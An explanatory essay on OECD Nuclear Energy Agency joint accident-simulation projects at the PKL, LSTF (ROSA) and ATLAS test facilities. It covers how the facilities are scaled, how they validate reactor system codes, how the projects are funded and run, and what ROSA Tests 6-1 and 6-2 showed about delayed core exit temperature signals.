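# Joint accident tests at shared nuclear facilities: the ROSA, PKL and ATLAS projects, and what they offer AI evaluation

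## What the test facilities are for and how three of them came to be shared

An integral test facility is a scaled model of a whole reactor cooling system in which electric heater rods stand in for the nuclear fuel. Engineers use it to simulate reactor accidents by, for example, opening a valve to imitate a broken pipe or cutting the power to the pumps, and they record how pressure, temperature and water level change. Since 2001, regulators, research institutes and companies, usually from ten to fifteen countries at a time, have jointly chosen and paid for such tests at PKL in Germany, the Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF) in Japan and ATLAS in Korea. These joint projects run under the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a semi-autonomous body within the OECD. Government institutes have more recently begun joint AI evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do), and the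 nuclear projects are an older case of countries testing a hazardous technology together.

### How a reactor sheds its heat

All three facilities model a pressurised water reactor. In such a plant, pumps drive water through the core at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at about 300 °C. The hot water flows through a pipe called the hot leg into a steam generator, a tall vessel full of thin U-shaped tubes. Heat passes through the tube walls into a separate body of water, which boils, and the steam drives the turbine. The cooled water returns to the core through the cold leg. Engineers call the circuit through the core the primary side and the circuit that drives the turbine the secondary side. A large plant has up to four primary loops around one reactor vessel.

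Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat. This decay heat starts at several per cent of full power and falls slowly. Something has to carry it away for as long as it lasts, normally the cooling water.

A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is one in which a break lets the reactor's cooling water escape. According to NEA's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012), LOCAs became the central safety issue for commercial reactors in the early 1970s. Regulators required every plant to have an emergency core cooling system that could cope even if a main coolant pipe broke completely in two. They also limited how hot the metal cladding around the fuel could get and how much it could oxidise.

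In a large break, the pressure collapses, the water rushes out and the cladding heats up until pressurised tanks and low-pressure pumps have refilled the vessel and flooded the core again. A small break drains the system slowly, and the leak carries off too little heat to cool the core, so the steam generators still have to remove some of the heat. *Integral Test Facility PKL* (Umminger, Dennhardt and colleagues, 2012) describes how they do this when most of the water is gone. The ordinary circulation breaks down, and steam rises from the core into the steam generator tubes, condenses there and runs back down. PKL tests showed that this removes the decay heat as long as the water in the vessel still reaches the top of the core. In a typical run with a small break in the cold leg, only two of the four high-pressure injection pumps worked while the secondary side cooled by 100 degrees an hour.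 The rods stayed covered by water, or by a mixture of water and steam, throughout.

The PKL team ran its first small-break tests in a hurry. It had been working through a series on large breaks when, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and partly melted. The team broke off the series and within a short time was simulating small breaks, the Three Mile Island sequence among them. Early risk studies pointed the same way: small breaks might contribute more to the overall risk than the dramatic severed pipe. (Umminger and his co-authors worked for AREVA NP, the reactor vendor that then owned PKL. Their measurements of water levels are one thing; the "enormous safety reserves" that they read into later tests are a vendor's judgement of its own kind of product.)

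### What the tests can prove

Nobody can break a main pipe in a working power station to see what happens, so evidence about full-size plants has to come from calculation. The closest experiments were at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in the United States, a model at about one-fiftieth scale and, according to the NEA, the only integral test facility with a nuclear core. In its last two tests, the operators let the fuel heat up until the cladding burst and fission gas escaped.

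A system code is a computer program that calculates how a reactor's coolant, pressure and temperatures change during an accident. It divides the cooling system into many small volumes and computes how much water, steam and heat pass between them at each time step. RELAP5 and TRACE are American system codes, CATHARE is French and ATHLET is German. Much of the physics in these codes consists of formulas fitted to experiments, such as those for how fast steam condenses on cold water, and a formula that works in a laboratory pipe may fail in a reactor. Users therefore need to validate a code by comparing its calculations with measurements to learn how far they can trust it.

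Validation has come to matter more because of the way regulators use these codes. At first, analysts made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure, which left a margin that covered a good deal of error. Two PKL tests of a large break illustrate this margin. The cladding got hotter and stayed hot for longer in the test with deliberately degraded emergency cooling than in the test under more realistic conditions. Later, as plant owners sought to raise power and make fuller use of their reactors, analysts moved to "best-estimate" calculations, which were as realistic as they could make them. Without the pessimistic margin, someone has to state how large the remaining error is, and that takes measurements.

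Validation uses two kinds of test. An integral test runs an accident in the whole system, with all its parts interacting. A separate-effect test isolates a single phenomenon or component, such as the bend in the hot leg, where rising steam can hold back water draining down. Validation needs both, because a code can match an integral test only because two errors cancel, and a code that gets every separate effect right can still go wrong when the effects interact. The NEA's Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI), through which member countries coordinate research on plant safety, drew up lists of tests for validating codes, which it calls validation matrices. Its experts first worked out which phenomena dominate each type of accident and then picked the existing tests that reproduce them.

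Those lists were weak on three-dimensional flow. In its final report on the first Japanese project, the NEA (2013) judged the codes strong on flow along a pipe but much less tested where water and steam separate into layers, mix unevenly or slosh between parallel channels. Many older experiments could not fill this gap because their instruments were too far apart to show how the water moved in three dimensions. Better-instrumented tests were one of the main things the Japanese facility could offer.

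Umminger and colleagues state that numbers for a full-size reactor have to come from further code calculations, even when the code has matched the test well. The test checks the code, and how well that check applies to a real plant depends on how the facility differs from the plant. The three shared facilities differ from their plants in different ways.

### Three models of three reactors

The table's PKL figures come from Umminger and colleagues, its LSTF figures from the NEA's report on the Japanese project, and its ATLAS figures from *KAERI Integral Effect Test Program and the ATLAS Design* (2006), which describes the Korean facility while it was still being built.

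| | PKL | LSTF | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reactor | Philippsburg 2, Germany (1,300 MW class, four loops) | Westinghouse-type plant with four loops | APR1400, Korea |
| Height | full | full | half |
| Volume | 1/145 | 1/48 | 1/288 |
| Pressure limit | 45 bar primary, 60 bar secondary | full reactor pressure | full reactor pressure |
| Built | first test January 1977 | 1985 | under construction in the 2006 paper |
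| Owner or operator | Framatome (earlier Siemens/KWU, then AREVA NP), Erlangen | Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), Tokai-mura | Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) |

Height matters so much because, once the pumps stop, only the difference in weight between hot and cold columns of water keeps it circulating through the loops. A full-height model with a small volume has to be very thin. PKL's flow passages are about a twelfth as wide, overall, as those of the real plant. Its heater rods and steam generator tubes are full size, but there are fewer of them (314 rods in the core). ATLAS reduces the cross-section of its reactor by about the same factor as PKL, and is half as tall. LSTF is by far the roomiest of the three, partly because it has two large loops where its reference plant has four.

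PKL's rods can deliver only 10 per cent of scaled full power, and those of ATLAS at most 8 per cent. That is enough for most purposes, because the accidents of interest mostly unfold after the reactor has shut down, when only decay heat remains.

PKL's ceiling of 45 bar is the more awkward limit. Some accidents start from a cold, shut-down plant and never reach that pressure. For many others, the team starts the test partway through the accident, when the plant's pressure would have fallen to 45 bar, and takes the starting conditions from a code calculation. A code therefore helps set up a test that people will later use to check codes. According to a scaling study cited by Umminger and colleagues, the relevant properties of water and steam change little between 40 and 80 bar. Where that is not enough, they bring in results from full-pressure facilities such as LSTF. PKL's strengths are its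 four complete loops, which allow different faults in different loops, and its roughly 1,500 measuring points.

### From national rigs to joint projects

Each of these facilities began as a national one. Siemens/KWU built PKL with support from the German research ministry, and Japan built LSTF in response to the Three Mile Island accident. PKL had run more than 150 integral experiments by 2011, and LSTF had run more than 180 before its first NEA project.

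The facilities were difficult to pay for. By the early 1980s, according to the NEA, governments could foresee that they would struggle to keep up national safety research without outside support. Ten member countries joined a project at LOFT in 1983, following a proposal from the United States. It was the NEA's first joint project devoted wholly to safety research. Concern grew again in the 1990s, and the CSNI set up senior expert groups in 1992 and 1995 to review the state of safety research. The second group urged the committee to organise cooperative projects itself.

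In 1997 the CSNI gave a narrower job to a third group, the Senior Group of Experts on Nuclear Safety Research Facilities and Programmes (SESAR/FAP). The group was to identify facilities and research programmes that were likely to close soon, and choose those that would most benefit member countries if they continued as an OECD project. Its advice was ready in 1999, but the NEA didn't publish it until 2001. For reactor cooling and containment, the group wanted to keep PKL, the Swiss containment facility PANDA and the Italian facility SPES, which were all in near-term danger of closure. It put LSTF and two North American facilities on a second list of facilities to watch and maintain over the longer term.

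In December 1999, according to the NEA, the committee took the group's advice and recommended an international project. The companies that ran the facilities proposed test programmes, schedules and costs. The NEA's secretariat helped turn these into a joint proposal, which went to member countries in mid-2000. The project, SETH (for "SESAR Thermal-Hydraulics"), started in April 2001 with tests at PKL and PANDA. NEA's *SESAR Thermal-Hydraulics (SETH) Project* lists fifteen participating countries. SPES dropped out because its host country would not support it, so a facility evidently needed its host's support as well as the experts' advice.

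LSTF was shared later, and two accounts explain why. According to the NEA's 2012 review, the CSNI monitored the facility, and a project followed when LSTF was in danger of shutdown. According to the final report on the Japanese project, JAEA decided in the early 2000s to propose a project so that member countries could use LSTF "more effectively and efficiently". The accounts are compatible, since an institute with an expensive facility and a thin budget has good reason to look for partners, but the second is more flattering. Either way, the offer came from the host, JAEA. The first project at LSTF was named ROSA, for "Rig of Safety Assessment", after Japan's long-running research programme.

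The 2012 review credits the expert group with inspiring every NEA joint project begun after 2000. That is a large claim, and the review's two authors were interested parties. Ashok Thadani had chaired the CSNI for four years, and Victor Teschendorff had chaired its programme review group for five. The link between the group's advice and the resulting project is well documented for PKL and PANDA, and at least plausible for LSTF. The review also reports that five key facilities survived the years 2000 to 2006 while other important ones shut down.

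ATLAS did not become a shared facility through a rescue. It was too new to be on the group's lists, and its first joint project began in 2014. NEA's *Advanced Thermal-hydraulic Test Loop for Accident Simulation (ATLAS) Project* describes that project as one of three new ones at existing facilities that examined questions raised by the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

### Who hosted when

| Project | Main facility | Start | End |
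|---|---|---|---|
| SETH | PKL and PANDA | April 2001 | 2006 |
| PKL-1 | PKL | January 2004 | May 2007 |
| ROSA | LSTF | April 2005 | March 2009 |
| PKL-2 | PKL | April 2008 | September 2011 |
| ROSA-2 | LSTF | April 2009 | March 2013 |
| PKL-3 | PKL | April 2012 | April 2016 |
| ATLAS | ATLAS | April 2014 | March 2017 |
| PKL-4 | PKL | July 2016 | September 2020 |
| ATLAS-2 | ATLAS | October 2017 | September 2020 |
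| ETHARINUS | PKL | October 2020 | September 2024 |
| ATLAS-3 | ATLAS | January 2021 | December 2024 |
| ATLAS-4 | ATLAS | January 2025 | December 2028 (planned) |
| SYSTHER | five facilities | first meetings October 2025 | 2028 (as proposed) |

Some of these dates are less certain than they look. The PKL tests under SETH ran from 2001 to 2003, but NEA's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects* gives June 2005 as the end of that part of the project. NEA's *Rig-of-safety Assessment (ROSA) Project* gives March 2013 as the end of ROSA-2, but the period in the title of its final report ends in 2012. The table omits a second SETH project because it dealt only with containments and used neither PKL nor LSTF.

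The projects in Germany, Japan and Korea overlapped. PKL in Germany was a host in every period until 2024, and for most of that time a second facility was also hosting a project: LSTF in Japan from 2005, then ATLAS in Korea from 2014. No agreement set the order of hosts. Hosts offered their facilities, and a follow-up project began when the members of a finished one still had questions and the host was willing. PKL-1 grew out of SETH in this way, as PKL-2 and ROSA-2 did out of the projects before them. Japan never hosted a third project. LSTF kept running under national and bilateral programmes, according to NEA's *Inside JAEA's LSTF*, and took part in the other hosts' later projects, including tests that repeated one facility's accident in another.

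The facilities have had no rota, but at least one project has been running in every month since April 2001. Some of this was luck, but the later projects were also deliberately coordinated. NEA's *Experimental Thermal Hydraulics for Analysis, Research and Innovations in NUclear Safety (ETHARINUS)* describes that project and ATLAS-3 as designed to complement each other, with a joint workshop in Barcelona in November 2023. Memberships also overlapped, with nine of the ten countries in ATLAS-2 also belonging to PKL-4.

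With PKL dismantled after ETHARINUS, the newest project, SYSTHER, has three operating agents (the organisations that run the facilities and carry out the tests) instead of the usual one main host. They are Framatome, LUT University in Finland and the French atomic energy commission, CEA. According to NEA's *Strengthening thermal-hydraulics research in nuclear safety*, nearly 60 people from 14 countries came to SYSTHER's first meetings in October 2025.

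## What a member pays, does and receives

Spain is a good example of an ordinary member. It has never run the main facility of a joint project, but it belonged to every PKL project from 2001 to 2024, both ROSA projects and the first three ATLAS projects. Its nuclear regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear (CSN), joins the NEA projects and passes most of the analysis to three universities, in Valencia, Barcelona and Madrid. Spanish law requires the CSN to publish its agreements with the universities in the official gazette, so anyone can look up the sums and duties.

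### What Spain spends at home

Two of these agreements run for four years each. The first covers work on PKL, ATLAS and RBHT, an NEA project at Pennsylvania State University on how water refloods hot fuel rods (Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear, 2020). The second omits PKL, which was closing, and adds SYSTHER and a project on spent fuel pools (Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear, 2024).

| | 2020 agreement | 2024 agreement |
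|---|---|---|
| CSN | €649,359 (58.4%) | €819,046 (56.9%) |
| Three universities | €463,097 (41.6%) | €620,204 (43.1%) |
| Total over four years | €1,112,456 | €1,439,250 |

This money pays for work in Spain: salaries, travel, computing, overheads and publications. The CSN's fees for the NEA projects come on top.

In the 2024 agreement, the universities' share consists of working hours by professors and other permanent staff, whom the universities pay anyway. The CSN's share includes €71,046 for the time of two of its own experts, one for 100 hours a year and one for 50. The remaining €748,000 is cash for five university groups, or €149,600 each. Each group's money covers one full-time researcher at €28,000 a year, some trips to project meetings and conferences, and a contribution to overheads. The CSN pays every six months, and only after it has accepted the reports due.

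A smaller agreement funded the joint workshop of ETHARINUS and ATLAS-3 in Barcelona. Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear (2023) put the cost at €20,000, of which the Spanish regulator would pay up to €12,000 and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya €8,000. The organisers expected 75 people and charged no registration fee. Both projects scheduled their regular committee meetings for the same week. The university was already coordinating a comparison of codes for ETHARINUS, and the regulator wanted the meetings in Spain so that more Spanish organisations could attend.

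### What the universities do for it

For each test that they study, the Spanish groups go through six steps:

1. They build a computer model of the test facility and adjust it.
2. They help to decide on the tests and calculate beforehand how a test should run.
3. They follow the test, take in the measurements and calculate it again.
4. They simulate an equivalent accident in a commercial plant.
5. They write a closing report.
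6. They turn the work into a report for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The fourth step matters most to a regulator. PKL models a German reactor and ATLAS a Korean one, but the CSN has to judge reactors in Spain.

The sixth step comes from a separate agreement. The NRC develops the RELAP5 and TRACE codes, and the CSN belongs to its programme for foreign users. Each member pays a fee and submits two technical reports a year that are good enough for the NRC to publish. Spain meets much of this obligation with analyses of PKL, ROSA and ATLAS tests, so it can use the same calculation for both the test project and the NRC programme.

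The NEA projects are less strict. According to the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear, their committees keep urging members to contribute calculations before and after the tests, which suggests that a member can pay its fee without doing any. Spain has a further reason to do them because it owes the NRC two reports a year.

### Who runs the tests and who decides

Framatome was the operating agent for the PKL projects and JAEA for the ROSA projects. KAERI is the operating agent for the ATLAS projects. Members steer each project through two committees. Their technical experts form the Programme Review Group (PRG), which meets twice a year to discuss the test design, the results and the computer simulations. The Management Board (MB) approves the programme and gives the operating agent the money for it. The CSN describes the same structure for PKL-4, ATLAS-2, ATLAS-3 and RBHT.

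The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's agreement for another of its projects, FIDES-II, is a useful guide to the rules on voting, payment and withdrawal. It is available in a Czech government register. In FIDES-II, organisations from 14 countries and the European Commission share research reactors and laboratories where they irradiate nuclear fuel and materials. The contracts for PKL, ROSA and ATLAS may differ from this agreement on any given point.

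Every member organisation has one representative on FIDES-II's management board, called the Governing Board. The board tries to decide by consensus, which means that nobody objects before a deadline. If somebody objects, members that together pay at least two thirds of the common fund can decide without the others. Members that together pay more than a third can therefore block a decision, but a small member can be outvoted on matters such as which experiments to run. Every member must approve certain decisions, including changing what each member pays, changing the project's purpose and admitting a new member.

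The NEA acts as secretariat and banker. It sends invoices once the board has approved them, keeps the accounts and takes an annual fee from the common fund. Members pay for their own staff and travel, the kind of spending the Spanish agreements cover. The hosts make most of the contributions in kind. A core group, which includes the operating agent, proposes each FIDES-II experiment and has to add money, work or both to what the common fund provides.

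A member can leave at six months' notice. It keeps the results produced up to that date and stays bound by the secrecy rules. If a member breaks its obligations, for instance by not paying, the chair can give it 60 days to fix the breach, and it counts as having withdrawn if it doesn't. Members get the results without any guarantee that they are accurate or complete, and use them at their own risk.

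The contract binds the organisations that sign it, not states. Governments designate which organisations may sign, but under its terms the contract is not an international agreement, and French law governs it, so a regulator or a company can join without a treaty.

### What a test costs

The budgets for PKL come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Primary Coolant Loop Test Facility (PKL) Project*, and those for the Japanese projects come from the NEA's page on ROSA. The NEA also gives a budget of €4.6 million for the ten tests planned in ATLAS-4. The figures in the last column were calculated by division.

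| Phase | Budget | Tests | Budget per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKL-1 | USD 3.6 million | 7 | USD 514,000 |
| ROSA | USD 4.2 million | 12 | USD 350,000 |
| PKL-2 | EUR 3.9 million | 8 | EUR 488,000 |
| ROSA-2 | USD 2.7 million | 6 | USD 450,000 |
| PKL-3 | EUR 4.58 million | total not given | – |
| PKL-4 | EUR 4.78 million | 8 | EUR 598,000 |
| ATLAS-4 | EUR 4.6 million | 10 (planned) | EUR 460,000 |

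So a test costs the joint project roughly half a million dollars or euros. The differences in cost per test are not very meaningful, because the budgets span twenty years and two currencies and are not adjusted for inflation. One "test" may also contain several runs. For example, a PKL-2 test on cooling the plant down with some steam generators empty had three. The PKL projects also included experiments at smaller facilities in Hungary and Finland, which may have used some of the budget.

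More seriously, the NEA does not state whether these budgets include the host's own spending. FIDES-II separates the common fund, which all members pay into, from the extra contributions made by each experiment's core group. If the figures for PKL, ROSA and ATLAS are common funds of that kind, the full cost of a test was higher, perhaps much higher. Either way, the budgets exclude the cost of building the facilities, which the hosts had already paid.

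Each member's fee is modest. The NEA lists thirteen countries in PKL-4. If they had split the budget equally, each would have paid about €368,000 over four years. They probably didn't split it equally; in FIDES-II, for example, a table sets each member's payment separately. If Spain paid about €368,000 to each of the three test projects in its 2020 agreement, its fees came to some €1.1 million, almost exactly what that agreement provides for analysis in Spain. This is a guess based on an average, but it suggests that a member who wants to use the tests should expect to spend about as much again on people who can analyse them.

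### How long the results stay closed

Members see the measurements first and accept restrictions in return. The Spanish universities work under two four-year agreements, from 2020 and 2024, which both make everything the work produces confidential by default. Every party must approve each disclosure, and the duty of confidentiality continues after the agreement ends. The researchers may still apply what they have learned to other projects without further conditions. The 2020 agreement gives all parties an equal share of any income from the results, while the 2024 agreement divides ownership according to what each party contributed.

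The NEA adds its own conditions, which delay publication. In 2020 the CSN reported that the NRC had published 41 Spanish reports during the previous phase of their cooperation, and that the last 18 had gone to the NRC only after the NEA's confidentiality conditions were met. Four years later, nine more reports were waiting for the same reason. According to the list of publications in the 2024 agreement, the first Spanish reports on ROSA tests came out in 2011, two years after that project ended, and reports on ROSA-2 tests came out in 2019, six years after that project ended. Writing and the NRC's own review may account for some of this time.

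In FIDES-II the board sets the length of the closed period. If it sets none, the period ends nine years after the contract came into force, after which any NEA member country can have the results on request. The nine years start with the contract, so members have exclusive use of a result from the fourth year for only about five years. During the closed period, members need the board's written approval to publish a result or present it at a conference, and outside experts must sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing the results.

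In FIDES-II, the results of an experiment belong to its core group. The other members may use them only for their own research and development.

Outsiders can request data packages for some completed projects from the NEA Data Bank, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's service for computer programs and data. These projects are PKL-1, PKL-2, PKL-3 and both ROSA projects. For PKL-4, which ended in September 2020, the agency lists a password-protected members' area but no data package.

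### Regulators, vendors and rival powers in one project

The Spanish agreements list regulators, the main reactor vendors, engineering firms, power companies, research institutes and universities as participants. One country can have several participants. In PKL-4, for example, the company behind Spain's Almaraz and Trillo plants took part alongside the CSN, as a member of a group of Siemens/KWU reactor owners.

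The 28 original signatories named in the FIDES-II contract show how mixed such a membership can be. The American ones are the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the power companies. Germany's GRS and France's IRSN, which provide regulators with technical expertise, also signed, as did the competitors Framatome, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Westinghouse's Swedish subsidiary. A regulator in such a project sees the same measurements, at the same time, as the companies whose safety calculations it has to check.

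The United States and China were both in PKL-4, according to the NEA, and also in ATLAS-2, according to the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear. The other members of ATLAS-2 were Belgium, France, Germany, Japan, Korea, Spain, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. For ATLAS-3, the 2024 agreement gives the same ten countries in the same words, so somebody may simply have copied the sentence. But the 2023 agreement, which covers ETHARINUS and ATLAS-3 together, also has both the United States and China on its list. (The Spanish lists for PKL-4 and for this pair of projects add Russia.)

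China is not a member of the NEA. Under the FIDES-II contract, only the government of an NEA member country can propose a new participant, so the PKL and ATLAS projects must have admitted Chinese organisations on wider terms. China also offered its own test facility, ACME, which is modelled on a Chinese reactor design. The 2020 agreement describes a plan, endorsed by the NEA, for an international exercise on ACME. The research institute of a Chinese state company would lead it, and Spain intended to take part.

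### Why pay for data that others get later?

If non-members eventually get the results, a country could save its fee by waiting. Waiting does less harm in this field than in most, because the physics of water and steam doesn't change and analysts still validate codes against tests that are decades old. A regulator with no urgent question could collect the data packages ten years late and lose little.

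Such free riding leaves the members unable to afford some tests. PKL-4 had neither the time nor the money for four kinds of test, which it kept on a reserve list in case new members joined, the project was extended or priorities changed. One of the four covered the loss of cooling in a shut-down plant with the reactor circuit open.

Early access is one answer to the problem, since members get the results several years before outsiders. It is most useful to a vendor with a new design to license or a regulator with a decision pending. For a country like Spain, a head start alone seems unlikely to justify four years of fees and more than a million euros of analysis.

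Members also have a say in what the facility tests. When PKL-4 left one subject open, the Japanese regulator proposed the simultaneous rupture of tubes in several steam generators, which an earthquake might cause, and the project adopted it. Joining early is worthwhile because a country that waits gets results from tests that others chose, but Spain did not always join early. The CSN's board approved membership of PKL-4 in March 2016, before the project began. It approved membership of ATLAS-2 only in June 2018, eight months after the start, and of ATLAS-3 in March 2022, about nine months after that project's agreement came into force. Slow paperwork is a more likely explanation than a deliberate decision to wait.

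The CSN gives another reason for joining, which has nothing to do with privileged access: an international consensus that countries should help to keep the test facilities going. A free rider benefits from this as much as a member does, so self-interest alone would not produce the money. Yet the money came. All thirteen countries in ROSA stayed for ROSA-2, and the Netherlands joined them. (Membership lists cannot show how many other countries considered joining and decided to wait.)

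Perhaps the best reason to pay is that the work trains people. A country that waits ten years for the NEA's data package gets the measurements from a test, but it still needs somebody who knows how to calculate the accident. According to the 2024 agreement, each Spanish group has had at least two doctoral researchers in every round of the programme. Some later joined the regulator, the companies that run the Spanish plants, Westinghouse or Spanish engineering firms.

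## ROSA in Japan: six test subjects, one left open to the members

The programme for the first ROSA project had five fixed subjects and a sixth left open for members' requests. Three of the twelve tests came under the open subject. One of these, which simulated a break at the top of the reactor vessel, raised doubts about a temperature signal that operators worldwide rely on in an accident.

The members chose the fixed subjects to test system codes on three-dimensional flow, where the codes were weakest, and to find out what happens when gas gets into the steam generators. The table follows the NEA's final report. Break sizes are percentages of the cold leg's cross-section, so a 1 per cent break corresponds to a hole about 7 cm wide in the full-size plant.

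| Test | Type | What JAEA simulated | First data report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | separate-effect | cold emergency water entering the cold legs during steady circulation | January 2007 |
| 1-2 | integral | 1% break in the hot leg, with emergency water entering the cold legs | September 2007 |
| 2 | separate-effect | water hammer from condensing steam (seven runs) | March 2008 |
| 3-1 | integral | 1% break in the cold leg, control rods fail | March 2007 |
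| 3-2 | integral | loss of feedwater, control rods fail | April 2008 |
| 4-1 | separate-effect | hot gas circulating in a severe accident, with argon in place of steam | May 2009 |
| 4-2 | separate-effect | the same with superheated steam | June 2009 |
| 5-1 | integral | 0.5% break in the cold leg, operators release steam, no gas enters | November 2007 |
| 5-2 | integral | the same with gas entering | April 2008 |
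| 6-1 | integral | 1.9% break at the top of the vessel | February 2006 |
| 6-2 | integral | 0.1% break at the bottom of the vessel | March 2006 |
| 6-3 | separate-effect | steam condensing on emergency water in a large break | September 2009 |

(The project page of the NEA, which the agency seems never to have fully updated, still counts only eight tests as done and two under the open subject.)

### How the members filled the open subject

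The members discussed four candidates. The first two, small breaks at the top and bottom of the reactor vessel, came from discoveries at American plants. In 2002, the vessel head at Davis-Besse in Ohio turned out to have lost part of its wall thickness. Control rods enter the vessel through nozzles in the head. If a crack runs all the way around one of these, the pressure may eject the nozzle and leave a hole at the top of the vessel. In 2003, a small amount of boron residue appeared around two nozzles at the bottom of the vessel at South Texas Project Unit 1. Reactor cooling water contains dissolved boron, so the residue pointed to a leak.

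The third candidate was a large break, in particular the steam that condenses on cold emergency water in the cold leg. Japanese safety analyses ignored this condensation and so overestimated the pressure in the containment building. This erred on the safe side, but a realistic estimate required measurements, and gas had disturbed most of the earlier ones. The fourth candidate was a small break in which the operators respond to the symptoms their instruments show, without first having to work out what has broken.

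This last candidate was a way of responding to an accident, so the members combined it with the tests of breaks at the top and bottom of the vessel, which left three tests. The merger mattered more than the choice of breaks, because the main finding of Test 6-1 concerned the signal that prompts operators to respond.

The open subject comes last in the programme, but JAEA ran that subject's two tests, both vessel breaks, first and had data from both within a year of the project's start. JAEA's staff had already published work on top and bottom breaks at LSTF, which must have helped. The final report doesn't attribute the candidates to particular members, so it is hard to tell how far the requests came from abroad and how far JAEA steered the project towards accident tests it already knew how to run.

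### JAEA calculates each test in advance

A subject such as "natural circulation under high core power" leaves nearly all the test conditions undecided, including the size of the break and when the operators step in. Before each test, JAEA calculated how the accident would unfold for several values of the main parameters and circulated the results. The members discussed them in the Programme Review Group and by e-mail before settling the detailed conditions. For the test of a break at the top of the vessel, JAEA sent out its calculations on 12 September 2005 and the first measurements on 17 February 2006.

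The members could choose a test that the host had not proposed. For Test 1-2, JAEA compared three options in May 2007: a 5 per cent break in the cold leg without high-pressure injection, a 1 per cent break in the cold leg with it, and a 5 per cent break in the hot leg without it. The test it ran that year was a fourth option, a 1 per cent break in the hot leg with high-pressure injection.

Tests 3-1 and 3-2, which simulate accidents where the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction, depended more heavily on calculation. In such an accident, a real core's power would rise or fall as the water around it heated up and boiled, but electric heater rods do not respond this way. JAEA therefore calculated a real core's power beforehand and programmed the heaters to follow that curve, capped at 10 MW, or 14 per cent of scaled full power. These tests measure how water and steam behave at a given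 power but do not check the behaviour of the nuclear core itself.

Tests 4-1 and 4-2 concerned a severe accident in which hot steam circulates between a damaged core and the steam generators and may weaken their tubes. A burst tube would let radioactive material bypass the containment. Using FLUENT, a three-dimensional flow program, JAEA calculated that the gas entering the hot leg had to be at least 100 degrees hotter than the secondary side for this circulation to start. The tests ran with differences of about 300 and 150 degrees. The circulation appeared as expected, with hot gas moving towards the steam generator along the top of the pipe and cooler gas returning along the bottom, at no more than about 0.3 metres per second.

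Only JAEA made these advance calculations, partly because there was little time before each test. For the accidents with breaks it mainly used a rather old version of RELAP5, which its staff knew well and had modified themselves. According to the NEA, the results disagreed with the measurements in many places, and Test 6-1 was one of the worst cases.

### Test 6-1: a break at the top of the vessel

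The hole in Test 6-1 was the size that a control rod nozzle would leave if the whole nozzle were ejected. JAEA assumed that the high-pressure injection pumps had failed completely and the plant had lost outside power. Auxiliary feedwater still reached the steam generators. The operators' remaining option was to open the relief valves on the secondary side. Releasing steam there cools the steam generators, which should lower the primary-side pressure until the accumulators, tanks of water under gas pressure, can empty into the cold legs.

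JAEA opened the valves when the core exit thermocouples read 350 °C, the criterion for Japanese plants. These sensors sit just above the fuel. While water covers the core, they show the boiling temperature. Once the upper part of the fuel is dry, the steam rising past it gets hotter than that, and the reading should climb.

The accident went as follows:

1. Water flowed out of the dome at the top of the vessel, and more water came up to replace it through the guide tubes in which the control rods slide.
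2. When the water level dropped below the openings at the bottom of these tubes, steam entered them and the break began to discharge steam alone. The primary pressure then fell quickly.
3. The top of the core came out of the water. At almost the same moment, the primary pressure fell below that of the secondary side. Steam from the core could no longer condense in the steam generators, so no water ran back to the core.
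4. The heater rods began to heat up rapidly. More than 230 seconds passed before the thermocouples reached 350 °C and JAEA opened the valves.
5. For a while the open valves achieved nothing. The secondary side was at a higher pressure than the primary side, so it first had to come down itself before it could cool anything.
6. The rods became so hot that LSTF's protection system automatically cut their power. The accumulators and later the low-pressure pumps finally refilled the system.

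The thermocouples responded late for several reasons. The steam flowed unevenly, streaming towards the guide tubes and the break. It mixed with cooler steam from the edge of the core, where the rods produced less heat, and the metal around the core exit was still relatively cold. The temperature at the sensors was therefore a poor guide to the temperature of the hottest rods below them.

JAEA's advance calculation had put the change from water to steam at the break much too late, because of errors in the calculated flow through the break and in how the model represented the guide tubes. In the test, the core dried out earlier than JAEA and the members had expected when they settled the conditions. They had meant both to study the thermocouples and to confirm that the operators' action worked, but the action failed when it was needed.

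How bad would this be in a reactor? The peak temperature in the test is no answer, since LSTF could turn its heaters down and a reactor can't switch off its decay heat. The group at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid repeated the accident in a calculation without the automatic power cut and found that the cladding might exceed 1,200 °C, roughly the usual regulatory limit. That is a calculation beyond the range of the measurements, for an accident in which all high-pressure injection fails. The delay itself may also differ in a full-size plant, because a small model has more metal for each kilogram of steam. (The Madrid group also looked at whether instruments that show the water level in the vessel would serve operators better.)

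The finding nevertheless applied far beyond Japan, since plants in many countries use core exit temperature to decide when to act. In 2008 a CSNI working group set up a task group to study it. In its 2010 report, the task group identified the three-dimensional flow of hot steam in the core as the key to the delay, and said that this flow depends on scale. ROSA-2 and PKL-2 therefore arranged to run the accident in both facilities. The members of ROSA also used a questionnaire to compare how they had modelled Test 6-1.

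### When gas gets into the steam generators

In Test 6-2, with the break at the bottom of the vessel, JAEA began to release steam 30 minutes after the safety injection signal rather than waiting for a temperature signal. The delay was in line with an international understanding of how long operators should have before anyone relies on them to act. The break was tiny, the core was still under water, and the plan worked for a long time.

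The trouble began when the accumulators ran out of water and the nitrogen that had driven it out followed it into the loops. Nitrogen doesn't condense, and in the steam generator tubes it hindered the steam from condensing. The primary pressure then fell much more slowly and stayed too high for the low-pressure pumps, while the water in the core boiled away. The pumps eventually started and cooled most of the core, but steam from the wetted rods raised the pressure again and stopped them. The core dried out a second time, and the protection system cut the power.

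The core exit thermocouples were misleading here too, for a different reason. On one side of the core, their readings rose after the core began to dry out. On the other side, the readings stayed at the boiling temperature because water dripped back over the thermocouples from the steam generator that was still condensing steam.

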